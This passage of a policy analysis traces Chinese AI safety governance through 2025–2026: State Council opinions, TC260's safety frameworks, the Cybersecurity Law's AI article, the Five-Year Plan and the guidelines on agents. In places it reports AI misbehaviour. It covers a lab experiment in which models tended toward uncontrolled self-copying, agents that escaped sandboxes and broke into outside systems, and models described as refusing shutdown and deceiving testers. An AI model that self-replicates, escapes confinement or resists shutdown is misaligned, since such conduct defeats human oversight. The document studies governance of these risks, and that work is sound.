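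In item 14, the State Council lists opaque models, invented facts and algorithmic bias as risks. It calls for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response systems, and for "categorized and graded management", which would allow stricter rules for more dangerous systems. It also calls for an "inclusive and prudent" approach, meaning that officials should not regulate too strictly too early. The item does not mention weapons or loss of control.

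The State Council also asks for "monitoring and early warning" in the governance field, but this means officials using AI to watch for disasters and threats to public order. It also wants systems for assessing models' capabilities so that developers can improve them. These passages are about AI as a tool and do not add to its supervision.

The NDRC, the state's economic planner, coordinates the initiative. That suits a policy on adoption, but it leaves unclear which agency should run the monitoring and warning systems. The CAC already ran the filings that item 13 mentions, but the State Council did not say whether the CAC should also run the new systems.

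### Framework 2.0

TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025, during National Cybersecurity Week, as it had done with version 1.0. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* translates the CAC's announcement. China's computer emergency response centre organized the drafting under the CAC's guidance, and Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) names Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors. The CAC describes the framework as a technical document, so it has no more legal force than version 1.0. Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), in the official *Science and Technology Daily*, credits the drafting to "the Chinese government", which makes the framework sound more authoritative than it is.

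The drafters wrote in the preface that AI had advanced "beyond expectation" (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). They cited reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and small but capable models that anyone can download.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent risks, risks from use | Adds derivative risks |
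| Grading | The general idea of grading AI systems | Three factors, five levels of risk |
| Safety guidelines | Arranged by role, such as developer or user | Arranged by stage, from research to use, with over 30 measures |
| Loss of control | The last of 26 risks | Also a governance principle, and first in an appendix on trustworthy AI |
| Weapons | Nuclear, biological and chemical | Adds missiles, and AI systems that look up outside documents |
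| Open-weight models | Much less attention | Inherited flaws, "malicious models" |
| Work | A vague line on changing views of employment | A fall in demand for "traditional labor" |

The new guidelines are more practical than the old ones. Geopolitechs gives examples from each stage: developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, companies should check outside tools for weaknesses before deployment, and operators should keep logs.

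#### Derivative risks

Derivative risks are the effects of widespread AI use on society and the environment. SESEC is right that this class is new. TC260 used only two classes in 2024, so Geopolitechs is wrong that version 1.0 already had it. Some of the risks in the class are older, since TC260 had already listed upheaval in work and family life and uncontrollable AI under the ethics of AI use.

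Its new warnings are more specific. It predicts that the value of labour will fall as capital, technology and data become more important. It also warns that people who rely on AI could lose the ability to learn and create by themselves, that "disorderly" construction of computing centres could use up electricity, land and water, and that users could become emotionally dependent on products that behave like people.

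Several of these warnings fit awkwardly with what the State Council had asked for three weeks earlier.

| Subject | State Council, August | TC260, September |
|---|---|---|
| AI companions | Develop apps for companionship, use AI for emotional comfort | Users may become dependent, which then shapes their behaviour |
| Open models | Give students course credit for contributing | Criminals will find it easier to train malicious models |
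| Computing power | Make breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" clusters | Disorderly building strains electricity, land and water |
| Jobs | Create new work, use agents where labour is short | Demand for traditional labour falls sharply |

The two bodies' aims overlap. The State Council also asked officials to assess risks to employment and to make computing environmentally friendly, and TC260 wants AI to develop. But a provincial official would probably put the State Council's adoption targets ahead of the standards committee's advice.

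#### Grading risks

TC260 grades a risk by how an AI system is used, how capable it is and how widely it is used. SESEC lists five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Under such a scheme, the same model might pose a low risk when writing advertisements for a shop and a major risk when helping to run a regional power grid.

The capability factor is the closest thing to a frontier trigger in TC260's framework, but it is only one of three factors. An extremely capable model that a laboratory tested in private would rate high on capability and perhaps low on the other two. A law with a pure frontier trigger, such as the European Union's computing-power threshold, would cover that model whatever its use.

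Sheehan and Singer find the grading system high-level and a little bureaucratic. The drafters left each sector's regulators to adapt it, so a health regulator and a transport regulator might define the grades differently. Ten days after publication, TC260 invited organizations to help write a formal standard on grading. According to SESEC, the title refers to grading AI applications, which suggests that the standard will grade products and their uses more than the underlying models.

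#### Preventing loss of control

TC260 added a governance principle in version 2.0 of the framework, 可信应用、防范失控, or "trusted application, preventing loss of control". In the appendix on trustworthy AI, TC260 asks for human control at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. It also suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These would let an operator shut down a system quickly, but only if someone noticed the problem in time and the system was still running on the operator's computers.

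In the second framework, TC260 extended version 1.0's warning about uncontrollable AI, adding that sudden, unexpected "leaps" in intelligence could not be ruled out. The addition is significant because a regulator who expects steady progress can wait for warning signs before acting, but a leap could come between rounds of tests.

Chinese researchers were already testing models for part of this behaviour. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes an experiment by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which gave 21 large language models a reason to copy themselves but no instruction to do so. In one scenario, demand on the system suddenly rose, and in the other, the model's computing resources shrank. Over half of the models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". The experiment shows that a standards committee could ask developers to test for self-copying,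 but the scenarios were artificial, so it doesn't show that any of these models would escape from a real company.

Two Chinese experts interpreted the new principle as addressing threats to humanity's survival. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the same Shanghai laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival as well as national security and social stability. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, said it had brought existential risks into policy. The CAC published Wang's commentary, which suggests that it was comfortable with this interpretation, though publication did not oblige it to act.

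According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence but gave it medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Sheehan and Singer expect China's binding rules to continue to focus mainly on controlling political content.

#### Weapons and open-weight models

TC260 also uses the phrase "loss of control" in a different sense, to warn of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Models learn from a broad range of texts, some of which contain basic knowledge of this kind. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and passes them to the model before it answers. TC260 fears that terrorists could use such a system to learn how to design and make a weapon.

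One of the second framework's countermeasures, repeated from version 1.0, is to keep sensitive material out of the training data. This would make the model less knowledgeable, but it would not stop the system from retrieving a dangerous document from elsewhere, which the framework also identifies as a way to obtain the knowledge. The government's white paper on arms control was narrower still. Concordia AI notes that it covered the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but no other ways AI could help with weapons of mass destruction.

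Sheehan and Singer call the framework China's first authoritative discussion of the risks of open-weight models. TC260 describes two risks: a flaw in a popular base model can spread to every product that other companies build on it, and criminals can retrain a downloaded model for their own purposes. To address both, the framework proposes better assessment of how flaws spread from base models. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, which is understandable because an assessment might catch an inherited flaw but would not hinder a criminal who deliberately removes a model's safeguards.

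A stricter policy would have significant drawbacks for China because its companies have released many open models and the State Council wants more of them. Even so, in a *Science* article, the lead drafters of two proposed AI laws and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek suggested "a more cautious approach" for frontier models because of possible extreme risks from misuse. They noted that Chinese rules largely exempt the open release of models.

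#### Guidance for whom?

Sheehan and Singer think that TC260 wrote the framework mainly for a domestic audience, although it came with an official English translation and the drafters call in places for international cooperation. The CAC released it at a domestic event, a week before a United Nations meeting where China presented a different AI initiative, and the drafters addressed much of it to Chinese regulators and developers. The intended audience matters because a framework written mainly for foreigners would be poor evidence of what Chinese companies should expect.

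They also expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Their example is the labelling of AI-made content, which became mandatory within a year of version 1.0. The example is not very strong, because China had required some labels since January 2023. Geopolitechs explains the framework's purpose more modestly, saying that the CAC was in no hurry to write more binding law after its rules on generative AI, and that TC260's yearly updates let the CAC keep its influence in the meantime.

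### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) reports that the amendments added the law's first article specifically on AI.

The first paragraph of the new Article 20 tells the state to do five things, in this order:

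1. support basic research on AI and key technologies such as algorithms
2. build infrastructure, including training data and computing power
3. improve ethical norms
4. strengthen risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision
5. promote the sound development and use of AI

Two of the five tasks in the first paragraph concern ethics or risk, and the other three concern promoting AI. The second paragraph is about using AI to improve cybersecurity. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) put safety in its headline, while the Library of Congress' *China* (2026) summarized the law's article on AI almost entirely as support for the technology. Both summaries are defensible, but neither reflects the full balance of the text.

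Legislators added the article late. The CAC had published a draft revision of the law in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the revision was mainly about penalties and consistency with newer laws. The legislature's Constitution and Law Committee explained the change in a report included in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. After the first reading, some Standing Committee members, local governments and members of the public asked for a response to the rapid development of AI, and the committee then proposed the article.

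On 24 October the committee recommended that the state "innovate and enhance AI safety supervision". Legislators changed the wording again before the Standing Committee adopted the final version on 28 October. They kept the reference to supervision but removed the call to innovate, and they added the *application* of AI to the things the state should promote, which moves the article slightly closer to AI Plus.

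Article 20 carries no penalty. It gives tasks only to the state, so a company cannot violate it, and none of the amended penalty articles refers to it. Concordia AI points out that the article is in the chapter on support and promotion, which describes in general terms what the state does.

The same amendment did raise fines for other offences, some of which could affect an AI company that runs an online service. The maximum fine for an ordinary network operator that neglects its security duties rose from 100,000 yuan to 2 million yuan (about $286,000) when the neglect causes harm as serious as a large-scale data leak. An operator that fails to stop the spread of prohibited information can now be fined up to 10 million yuan in the worst cases. These penalties cover data and content, as China's binding AI rules already did, so they would not apply to a laboratory simply for training a dangerous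 model.

Article 20 could still be useful to a regulator, which cannot base new obligations on a Party resolution alone. The CAC can now cite a statute that directs the state to supervise AI safety. It is less certain that such a general sentence could justify, for example, compulsory tests of frontier models, and a cautious drafter would probably look for a more specific legal basis.

The legislature also added an article placing cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership and Xi's holistic national security concept (Article 3 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2025). Caixin sees the AI article as part of a move towards sector-by-sector regulation, and Concordia AI sees a strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a general AI law.

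### Tracing the words back to April

The AI Plus opinions show the strongest evidence of drawing on the April session. Both texts list the three systems in the same Chinese words and the same order, 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应, and CSET's English translations also show the match. Officials had used each element before, but Xi had put this exact series together for AI only four months earlier. The State Council also repeated his phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable" and his description of AI as an "international public good".

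This copying shows that the State Council was following Xi's text, but not that he changed its plans. The word "deepening" in the opinions' title implies that the AI Plus initiative was already running. Its main theme also comes from the April readout, whose headline, in CSIS's translation, includes the instruction to "highlight application-oriented approaches". If the session influenced the opinions, it influenced the promotion of AI at least as much as its supervision.

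The evidence is weaker for Framework 2.0. TC260 had published version 1.0 during the same week of the previous year, so an update was due. In January 2025, three months before the session, it had released a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out version 1.0. Frontier risks had also entered technical standards plans before April, according to AI Safety in China. Framework 2.0 itself credits the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and recent advances in technology.

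Xi had also raised the subject before April that year. On 28 February he told a Politburo study session on "constructing a safer China" that AI safety was part of public security, alongside disaster prevention and food safety, and called for preventing such risks in advance. Either session may or may not have encouraged TC260's drafters. The committee's emergency response guidelines, published a week after the framework, fit Xi's April request more closely, though TC260 had already proposed emergency plans and drills in 2024.

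The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law was absent from the draft at first reading, so the most common objection to crediting the leadership, that the work was already under way, does not apply. The article uses the same term for safety supervision, 安全监管, as the plenum's clause, and the Constitution and Law Committee said the amendment as a whole would implement the Central Committee's decisions. But Chinese legislators say this routinely, and the committee attributed the AI article itself to suggestions from members, local governments and the public. Legislators also left out early warning and emergency response, the two parts of Xi's April request that would have added most to the article.

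## October 2025 to March 2026: the Fourth Plenum and the 15th Five-Year Plan

The Central Committee adopted its Recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan on 23 October 2025, five days before the legislature added an AI article to the Cybersecurity Law. The State Council expanded them into the Outline, the full plan for 2026–2030, which the NPC approved on 12 March 2026. The Recommendations' single sentence on governing AI became most of a section in the Outline, which also includes Xi's request for monitoring, early warning and emergency response that the Recommendations had left out. Neither document proposes special supervision for the most capable models.

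### One sentence in the Recommendations

*Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025) has 61 paragraphs, four of which mention AI by name. Paragraph 8 lists embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) among the industries of the future. Paragraph 24 offers AI cooperation to countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, and paragraph 50 is about national security.

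Nearly all the AI policy is in paragraph 14, on digital technology. The Central Committee wants officials to advance AI Plus "across the board" and to use AI in industry, culture, public wellbeing and social governance. It also wants China to gain an edge in industrial applications. The sentence on governance follows. Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)* translates it as "Strengthen AI governance, improve relevant laws, regulations, policy systems, application norms, and ethical guidelines." The next topic is online platforms.

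The official English version has "application standards" where Geopolitechs has "application norms". Xi had used the original Chinese term in April for rules on how people use AI, though the official translation could make a reader think of technical standards such as those from TC260.

| Element | Xi, April 2025 | Recommendations, October 2025 | Outline, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" | None | Data abuse, deepfakes, privacy breaches |
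| Rules | Speed up laws, policies, application norms and ethics | Improve the same four | Improve the same four |
| Monitoring, early warning, emergency response | Requested | Absent | Requested |
| Aim | Safe, reliable and controllable AI; "beneficial", "safe" and "fair" development | None for safety | "Benefits, safety, and equity" |
| Existing regulatory tools | Not named | Not named | Algorithm registration, security assessment |

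The Central Committee repeated Xi's list of rules in the same order but left out his demand for speed and his references to risks, warning systems and the aim of controllable AI. It kept only the part of his request that regulators were already carrying out.

Lack of space probably explains some of this, since the same document has to cover grain reserves, pensions and rural toilets. But it cannot explain everything, because paragraph 37 calls for "assessment, monitoring, and early warning" of effects on employment, and paragraph 51 calls for early warning of floods and other natural disasters. Still, the State Council restored the missing words about AI within five months, so a deliberate change of policy is unlikely.

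Paragraph 50 matters more for AI's formal status. The Central Committee asked for stronger national security capacity in ten emerging fields, listing AI third, after cyberspace and data. The government's white paper had listed AI as a security field in May, but a plenum document has far more authority. The Central Committee did not explain what "capacity" in AI means. It could mean the ability to stop a dangerous system or to build advanced AI without foreign chips. Either way, the same paragraph requires officials to treat political security as the top priority.

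In July 2024 the Central Committee included AI in its paragraph on public safety, alongside disaster relief and workplace accidents. The corresponding paragraph of October 2025 covers those subjects again but omits AI. This weakens Sheehan's inference that the leaders saw AI as a threat comparable to disasters, because he based it partly on the subjects listed beside AI, and these had changed within fifteen months. The term "AI safety supervision system" does not recur either. The 2024 instruction, with its 2029 deadline, was still in force, but the Central Committee did not specify in the new plan what the system should be.

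The day after the plenum, Science Minister Yin Hejun explained how his ministry would carry out the Recommendations. He named four tasks: research, AI Plus, governance and international cooperation (*“15th Five-Year Plan” Recommendations Clarify Priorities for the Information and Communications Industry*, People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2025). On governance, he repeated the Central Committee's list and announced no new measures.

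### What the Outline adds on safety

The Outline is much longer, with 62 chapters. AI Safety China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a special edition of Concordia AI's newsletter, counts 30 mentions of AI. Most concern chips, computing power, data and the use of AI in the economy. The main passage on safety is in Chapter 14, in a section on regulation that also covers online platforms. The table draws on EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an unofficial English translation from a project on Chinese legal reform.

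| What the State Council promises | What China already had |
|---|---|
| Stronger algorithm registration and security assessment | A registry and self-assessments since 2022 |
| Risk management over the whole life of an AI system | TC260's voluntary guidelines, arranged by stage |
| Management of technology applications by tier | TC260's five levels of risk, also voluntary |
| A regulatory framework for AI training data | Sampling and filtering rules for public chatbots |
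| A crackdown on data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches | Rules on deepfakes since 2023, the Personal Information Protection Law |
| "Exploring" who owns AI output and how developers, operators and users share liability | Scattered provisions, such as a user's responsibility for labelling some copies |

Registration and security assessment are the most familiar items, and both apply to services offered to the public. EUCLERA's translation uses the verb "strengthened", which suggests closer scrutiny more clearly than "optimize" in the AI Plus opinions, though a translator's choice of verb is weak evidence.

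Risk management over a system's whole life, from design and training data through testing and release to retirement, could go further. A binding rule for every stage would close a gap in China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which leave out models that a laboratory trains and uses only internally. However, the State Council did not define the stages or name an agency to supervise them. It also promised tiers for *applications* of technology, which suggests placing a medical chatbot in a higher tier than a shopping assistant more than it suggests grading the models themselves.

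The only AI harms the section names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. It does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. AI Safety China calls the three harms a narrow slice of the risks, but also calls it sensible for a five-year document to favour general mechanisms over specific risks. That is a good reason to leave out particular dangers but a poor reason to name only these three, since a list of current abuses will become outdated sooner than a general reference to severe risks. All three are things that people do with AI, and Chinese regulators were already acting against them.

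A box on frontier science may be more useful to researchers who work on severe risks. In it, the State Council promises deeper research on interpretability and on AI data governance and security, though the same entry lists chips and basic software first. Interpretability could help a laboratory detect a model that deceives its operators, but it would also help a bank explain why it refused a loan. The State Council does not say which use it has in mind.

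The part of the Outline on national security covers grain, oil and hidden local debt at length but does not name AI. The State Council wrote only of "emerging fields" there, although the Central Committee had listed AI among them in October. As a result, almost everything in the plan about AI safety appears alongside the promotion of AI, in the part on digital development.

### Jobs

The State Council was more practical about employment. It wanted a mechanism for surveying AI's effects on jobs, and support to keep workers in their posts, retrain those who had to move and help them find work. It also wanted to use AI's potential to create jobs, and to use robots where labour was scarce or conditions were dangerous.

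AI Safety China describes employment as a distinct and prominent concern of the plan, and reports that the government had announced a separate policy document on the subject earlier in 2026. Employment is easier for planners to handle because labour officials already count the unemployed and pay for training, and the plan sets a target of keeping urban unemployment below 5.5%. The plan has no comparable indicator for dangerous AI behaviour.

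Official concern about AI and jobs goes back to the 2017 AI plan. In the Outline, the State Council gave labour officials the new task of responding to this concern.

### "Exploring pathways towards general AI"

The State Council encourages research on AI agents, embodied intelligence and several other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI", a phrase that was not in the Recommendations. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either "artificial general intelligence", usually defined as a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks, or "general-purpose AI". According to AI Safety China, this is the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since the Politburo mentioned it in 2023.

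"Exploring" commits officials to very little. The document also uses the word for a possible trial of spring and autumn school holidays. On chips, by contrast, it states that China *will* develop high-performance products. The wording gives no date for general AI and doesn't imply that the government expects to reach it by 2030.

The word "pathways" also leaves the method open. AI Safety China takes the plan as further evidence that Beijing is not relying only on scaling up large models. The box on frontier science supports this reading, since it lists a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" under brain research. But the State Council also wants feasibility studies for ultra-large-scale computing clusters, which a company would need to train much larger models.

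The State Council attaches no safety condition to research into general AI, but a chapter later it asks departments to introduce large language models into government work in a "safe, prudent, and orderly manner". It also calls for a comprehensive system for evaluating what models can do, which a regulator could in principle use to decide which models need extra supervision. This request appears in the section on improving algorithms, so its main purpose is probably to help developers.

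### The other documents of March 2026

The NPC meets every March at the same time as the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body. Together the meetings are called the Two Sessions, and ministers use them to present their plans for the year.

Premier Li Qiang delivered the government work report, which reviews the past year and sets priorities for the next. He called for "improving AI governance", language that Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety China, did not find in any earlier work report. Concordia AI thinks the addition may mean more regulation in 2026. Li also wanted people and companies to adopt AI agents faster, and he praised Chinese open-source models. People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) notes that the report was also the first to propose a new form of the "intelligent economy", a phrase about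 growth.

The NDRC was more specific. In its 2025 report, it had asked for safety and ethics to be part of AI research and applications. In 2026, it called for faster construction of an "AI safety risk prevention and control framework" and for progress on AI legislation. This was a firmer commitment, because an agency can build a framework and inspectors can check it. But the NDRC also coordinates AI Plus, and its minister cited a projection at his press conference that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030.

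The legislature's Standing Committee promised only to strengthen its research on AI legislation, which was almost exactly what it had promised the year before. The justice minister went a little further and pledged to speed up both research and legislation.

Of the ministers who discussed AI, only MIIT's dwelt on control. He said he wanted to "especially emphasize" safety, and that AI must be used by people, serve them and remain under their control, an idea that dates back at least to the ethical norms of 2021. Most of the others repeated the plan or the work report.

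Some delegates were blunter. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities and wide permissions could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. The founder of another security company, 360, warned of "hacker agents". Both wanted more AI in cyber defence, which their companies sell, so their remarks are better evidence that the subject was acceptable to raise in Beijing than that the danger was near. Miao Wei, a former minister of MIIT, proposed an emergency mechanism for AI with regular drills. None of these suggestions obliged the government to act.

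### How the plan binds officials

The law on development plans took effect on the day the NPC approved the Outline, according to Caixin's *China Enacts Law to Codify National Development Planning* (2026). China Policy's *Two Sessions* (2026) presents the law as a way to centralize power. Local governments and ministries had been free to adjust plans when their leaders changed, and the law takes away much of that freedom. This makes it harder for a province to drop one of the Outline's AI tasks simply because a new governor prefers another.

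The Outline also requires regions and departments to draw up detailed measures and report their progress to the Central Committee. The State Council will evaluate the plan halfway through and at the end.

The pressure on an official depends largely on the kind of target. The Outline has 20 main indicators, of which eight are binding and twelve are "anticipatory", meaning that the government expects to reach them mostly by creating good conditions. The State Council divides up and assigns responsibility for the binding indicators. Forest coverage, for example, must rise to 25.8% by 2030, so Beijing can give a province its share and ask the governor about the result.

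None of the 20 indicators measures AI or its safety. The closest is the digital economy's core industries' share of GDP, which should rise from 10.5% to 12.5%, and that target is anticipatory, not binding. The State Council also promises to assign responsibility for tasks that safeguard security. Officials could argue that these include supervising AI, or that they don't, since the AI passages are outside the security part. With no number to report, a province could satisfy the instruction on risk management by holding meetings and issuing a notice.

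The State Council also gives priority in central spending to the plan's major tasks, policies and projects, many of which the plan lists in numbered boxes. The boxes include AI chips, applications of AI and the survey of AI's effects on jobs, but their only item on the supervision of AI is a line on security research. A ministry that wants inspectors or a testing centre for frontier models would have to obtain the money through an annual budget, and could cite only general language in the Outline to support its request.

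The plan binds only officials, so an AI laboratory that declined to manage risks throughout a model's life would break no rule until the legislature or a regulator wrote one. The State Council is more definite about rules in other fields, promising to write regulations for a unified national market and to advance legislation on driverless cars, new medicines and low-altitude flight. For AI, it promises to "improve" the rules, which officials could do by amending a single standard.

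The specialized national plans that follow the Outline may add more detail. Before ministries submit a plan to the Central Committee or the State Council for approval, they must clear it with the government's planning authorities, so the NDRC will be able to check a plan on AI safety against the goals of AI Plus.

### Continuity or a higher priority

AI Safety China sees a meaningful rise in attention to AI safety and governance compared with the plan for 2021–2025, which only briefly mentioned innovation in AI safety technology. But it finds no sharp break with the policy of 2024 and 2025. Many phrases on AI development come nearly word for word from the AI Plus opinions, and the safety passages closely follow what Xi said in 2025.

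The strongest evidence that AI safety rose as a priority is the rank of the bodies and documents that addressed it. By March 2026, the Central Committee had listed AI as a security field, the premier had mentioned AI governance in his annual report, and the 15th Five-Year Plan had included the warning systems Xi called for. A provincial official who wanted to spend time on AI risks could now cite all three, whereas two years earlier the best available authority was a 2017 cabinet plan.

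The comparison with the previous plan somewhat overstates the increased emphasis on safety, because the new plan expanded the coverage of AI as a whole. The earlier plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the new one calls for its use in factories, clinics, classrooms and government offices, so more text on governance was to be expected. The Outline contains no trade-off in favour of safety, such as a slower rollout or a test that a model must pass before its developer can use it. Such a trade-off would be stronger evidence than additional text that safety had gained priority.

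The plan therefore mostly continues existing policy, although it gives AI safety a higher priority. Regulators already had most of the tools it lists. Its least familiar promises, on liability and on oversight across a system's whole life cycle, might eventually lead to new duties for developers, but in March 2026 they had no agency, budget or deadline assigned to them.

The NDRC's later statements fit this reading. In November 2026 its officials held a news conference on deepening AI Plus until 2030, which China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) covers as a story about growth. Ten days later China Central Television reported the NDRC's priorities for the plan period. The list began with dangerous or exhausting tasks that AI could take over in mining, work at heights and disaster relief, followed by test bases for AI in manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine. It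 ended with promises to improve governance rules, "optimize" the regulatory environment and respond to AI's effects on society.

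## 2026: rules for AI agents and the third safety framework

On 8 May 2026, eight weeks after the NPC approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued guidelines on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks by using software tools. Four months later, TC260 published the third version of its safety framework, which describes models that refuse to shut down, deceive their testers and break into real computer systems. Companies do not have to follow either document. The binding rules that regulators completed in spring 2026 cover emotional companions and ethics reviews.

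### The May guidelines on agents

Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the guidelines, whose full title is Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The three agencies wrote that they were carrying out the State Council's AI Plus opinions, a policy on AI adoption. The agencies want agents used in factories, clinics, courts and government offices. Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

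The guidelines are opinions, so they place no direct duty on companies. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, nevertheless describes them as requiring developers to get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. In the translated text, these abilities are the aim of a passage on research. The agencies want better tools for detecting manipulated inputs and abnormal behaviour, so that people can stop an agent and repair the damage. They do not say who must build the tools, or that an agent must have them before launch.

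A real duty could come later through the mandatory standards that the agencies support for agents in healthcare, transport, the media and public security.

The guidelines also divide an agent's decisions into three kinds: those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorization and those that the agent may make alone. The agencies did not assign particular actions to these groups, but in a travel app, for instance, the agent might compare flights by itself, ask before sending passport details and leave the payment to the user. The agencies also said that users should keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. The final say protects users only if they can use it before an action takes effect, because they may not be able to recover money that the agent has already sent to a fraudster.

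How closely officials supervise an agent depends on where people use it and what harm it could do. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's own regulator decide which uses to permit and can require filings, tests and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the agencies rely on companies' self-assessments, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

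The agencies list data poisoning, altered algorithms and "loss of operational control" among the security risks. Geopolitechs notes that catastrophic risk is not central to the document, and reports that many Chinese experts think stories about runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, when in practice people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and access, or switch it off.

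Two incidents that summer suggest that such limits on access are unreliable because agents can find ways around them. In July OpenAI agents escaped confinement and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, according to The Straits Times, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of a sandbox, or isolated test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute.

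Events in the market, as well as AI Plus, influenced the guidelines. Earlier in the year, the popularity of OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, led Chinese cybersecurity authorities to issue several warnings, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). TC260 had made agents one of six priorities for its AI safety standards in 2026. That spring it published a 90-page report identifying 11 threats from agents and proposing eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. Most of the threats were ordinary operational ones, such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools, but the report also covered ways to limit an agent's autonomy and to intervene in a running system.

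### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi gave the keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) reports that it was the first time he had attended in person. Premier Li Qiang had spoken at the two previous conferences, so Xi's attendance gave the subject a higher political rank.

Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should pay close attention to both its intrinsic and its derivative risks. The demand for human control had already appeared in the 2021 ethical norms and in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. The standards committee TC260 had used "inherent" and "derivative" the year before as the names of two of the three classes of risk in Framework 2.0. If Xi's Chinese wording matches, as the English suggests, he was using the committee's terms.

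The leadership's language also passed down to drafters, as it usually does. CGAIG's *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University, reproduces state television's commentary on Xi's speech. The slogan in its title closely resembles one that TC260 put in the preface of Framework 3.0 two months later (以人为本、向上向善). In the same preface, TC260 says it is seeking the correct answers to AI's four "questions of the times" (时代之问) but does not list them. The phrase presumably refers to Xi's speech, since drafters often leave out the details of a leader's recent formula when officials already know it.

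The speech also had a diplomatic purpose. South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping calls for ‘openness’, opposes ‘one country’ rule in AI* (2026) led with Xi's objection to control of AI by a single country. According to DigiChina, the conference took place during a dispute in which China and the United States were taking retaliatory cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models. Xi wanted other governments to see China as the responsible power, and a promise to keep AI under human control served that aim. This makes it harder to tell from the speech what he wanted from regulators at home.

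Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI and one of the experts at the conference, told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, that he was hearing more discussion in China of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, especially the risks frontier models pose to them. Sixth Tone also reported that attention was moving from harmful text to agents that act on their own.

### What is new in Framework 3.0

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September, at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week. The official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), says that TC260 worked under the CAC's guidance with companies and research bodies, including the CAC's data and technology centre. The notice links the first two versions to Xi's 2023 Initiative and the third to new trends in AI, but does not mention the Third Plenum.

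The framework remains voluntary, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) has excerpts in English. In the Chinese version, 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), he also advises companies to meet the framework before a regulator applies it.

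#### Self-improvement and catastrophic risks

In the preface, TC260 says that over the past year AI has moved from answering questions to performing tasks. It also says that models and algorithms already show a self-accelerating tendency to learn, optimize and improve themselves recursively, so that each improvement helps to produce the next. It calls for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) over whether this development will outpace people's ability to predict and control it.

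In 2025 TC260 wrote only that it could not rule out sudden leaps in intelligence. A year later it described a process that it believed had begun. In the preface it calls for attention and vigilance, but it sets no test and does not ask laboratories to report when their models start doing AI research.

TC260 opens its governance principles by calling for active study of shared principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks (灾难性风险的共识性准则). It does not define a catastrophe there or say who should agree on the principles. They are probably meant to be international, because TC260 also wants to build an international consensus on preventing loss of control. The sentence calling for this study also makes innovation and development the "first priority", so it gives regulators little basis for delaying a powerful model.

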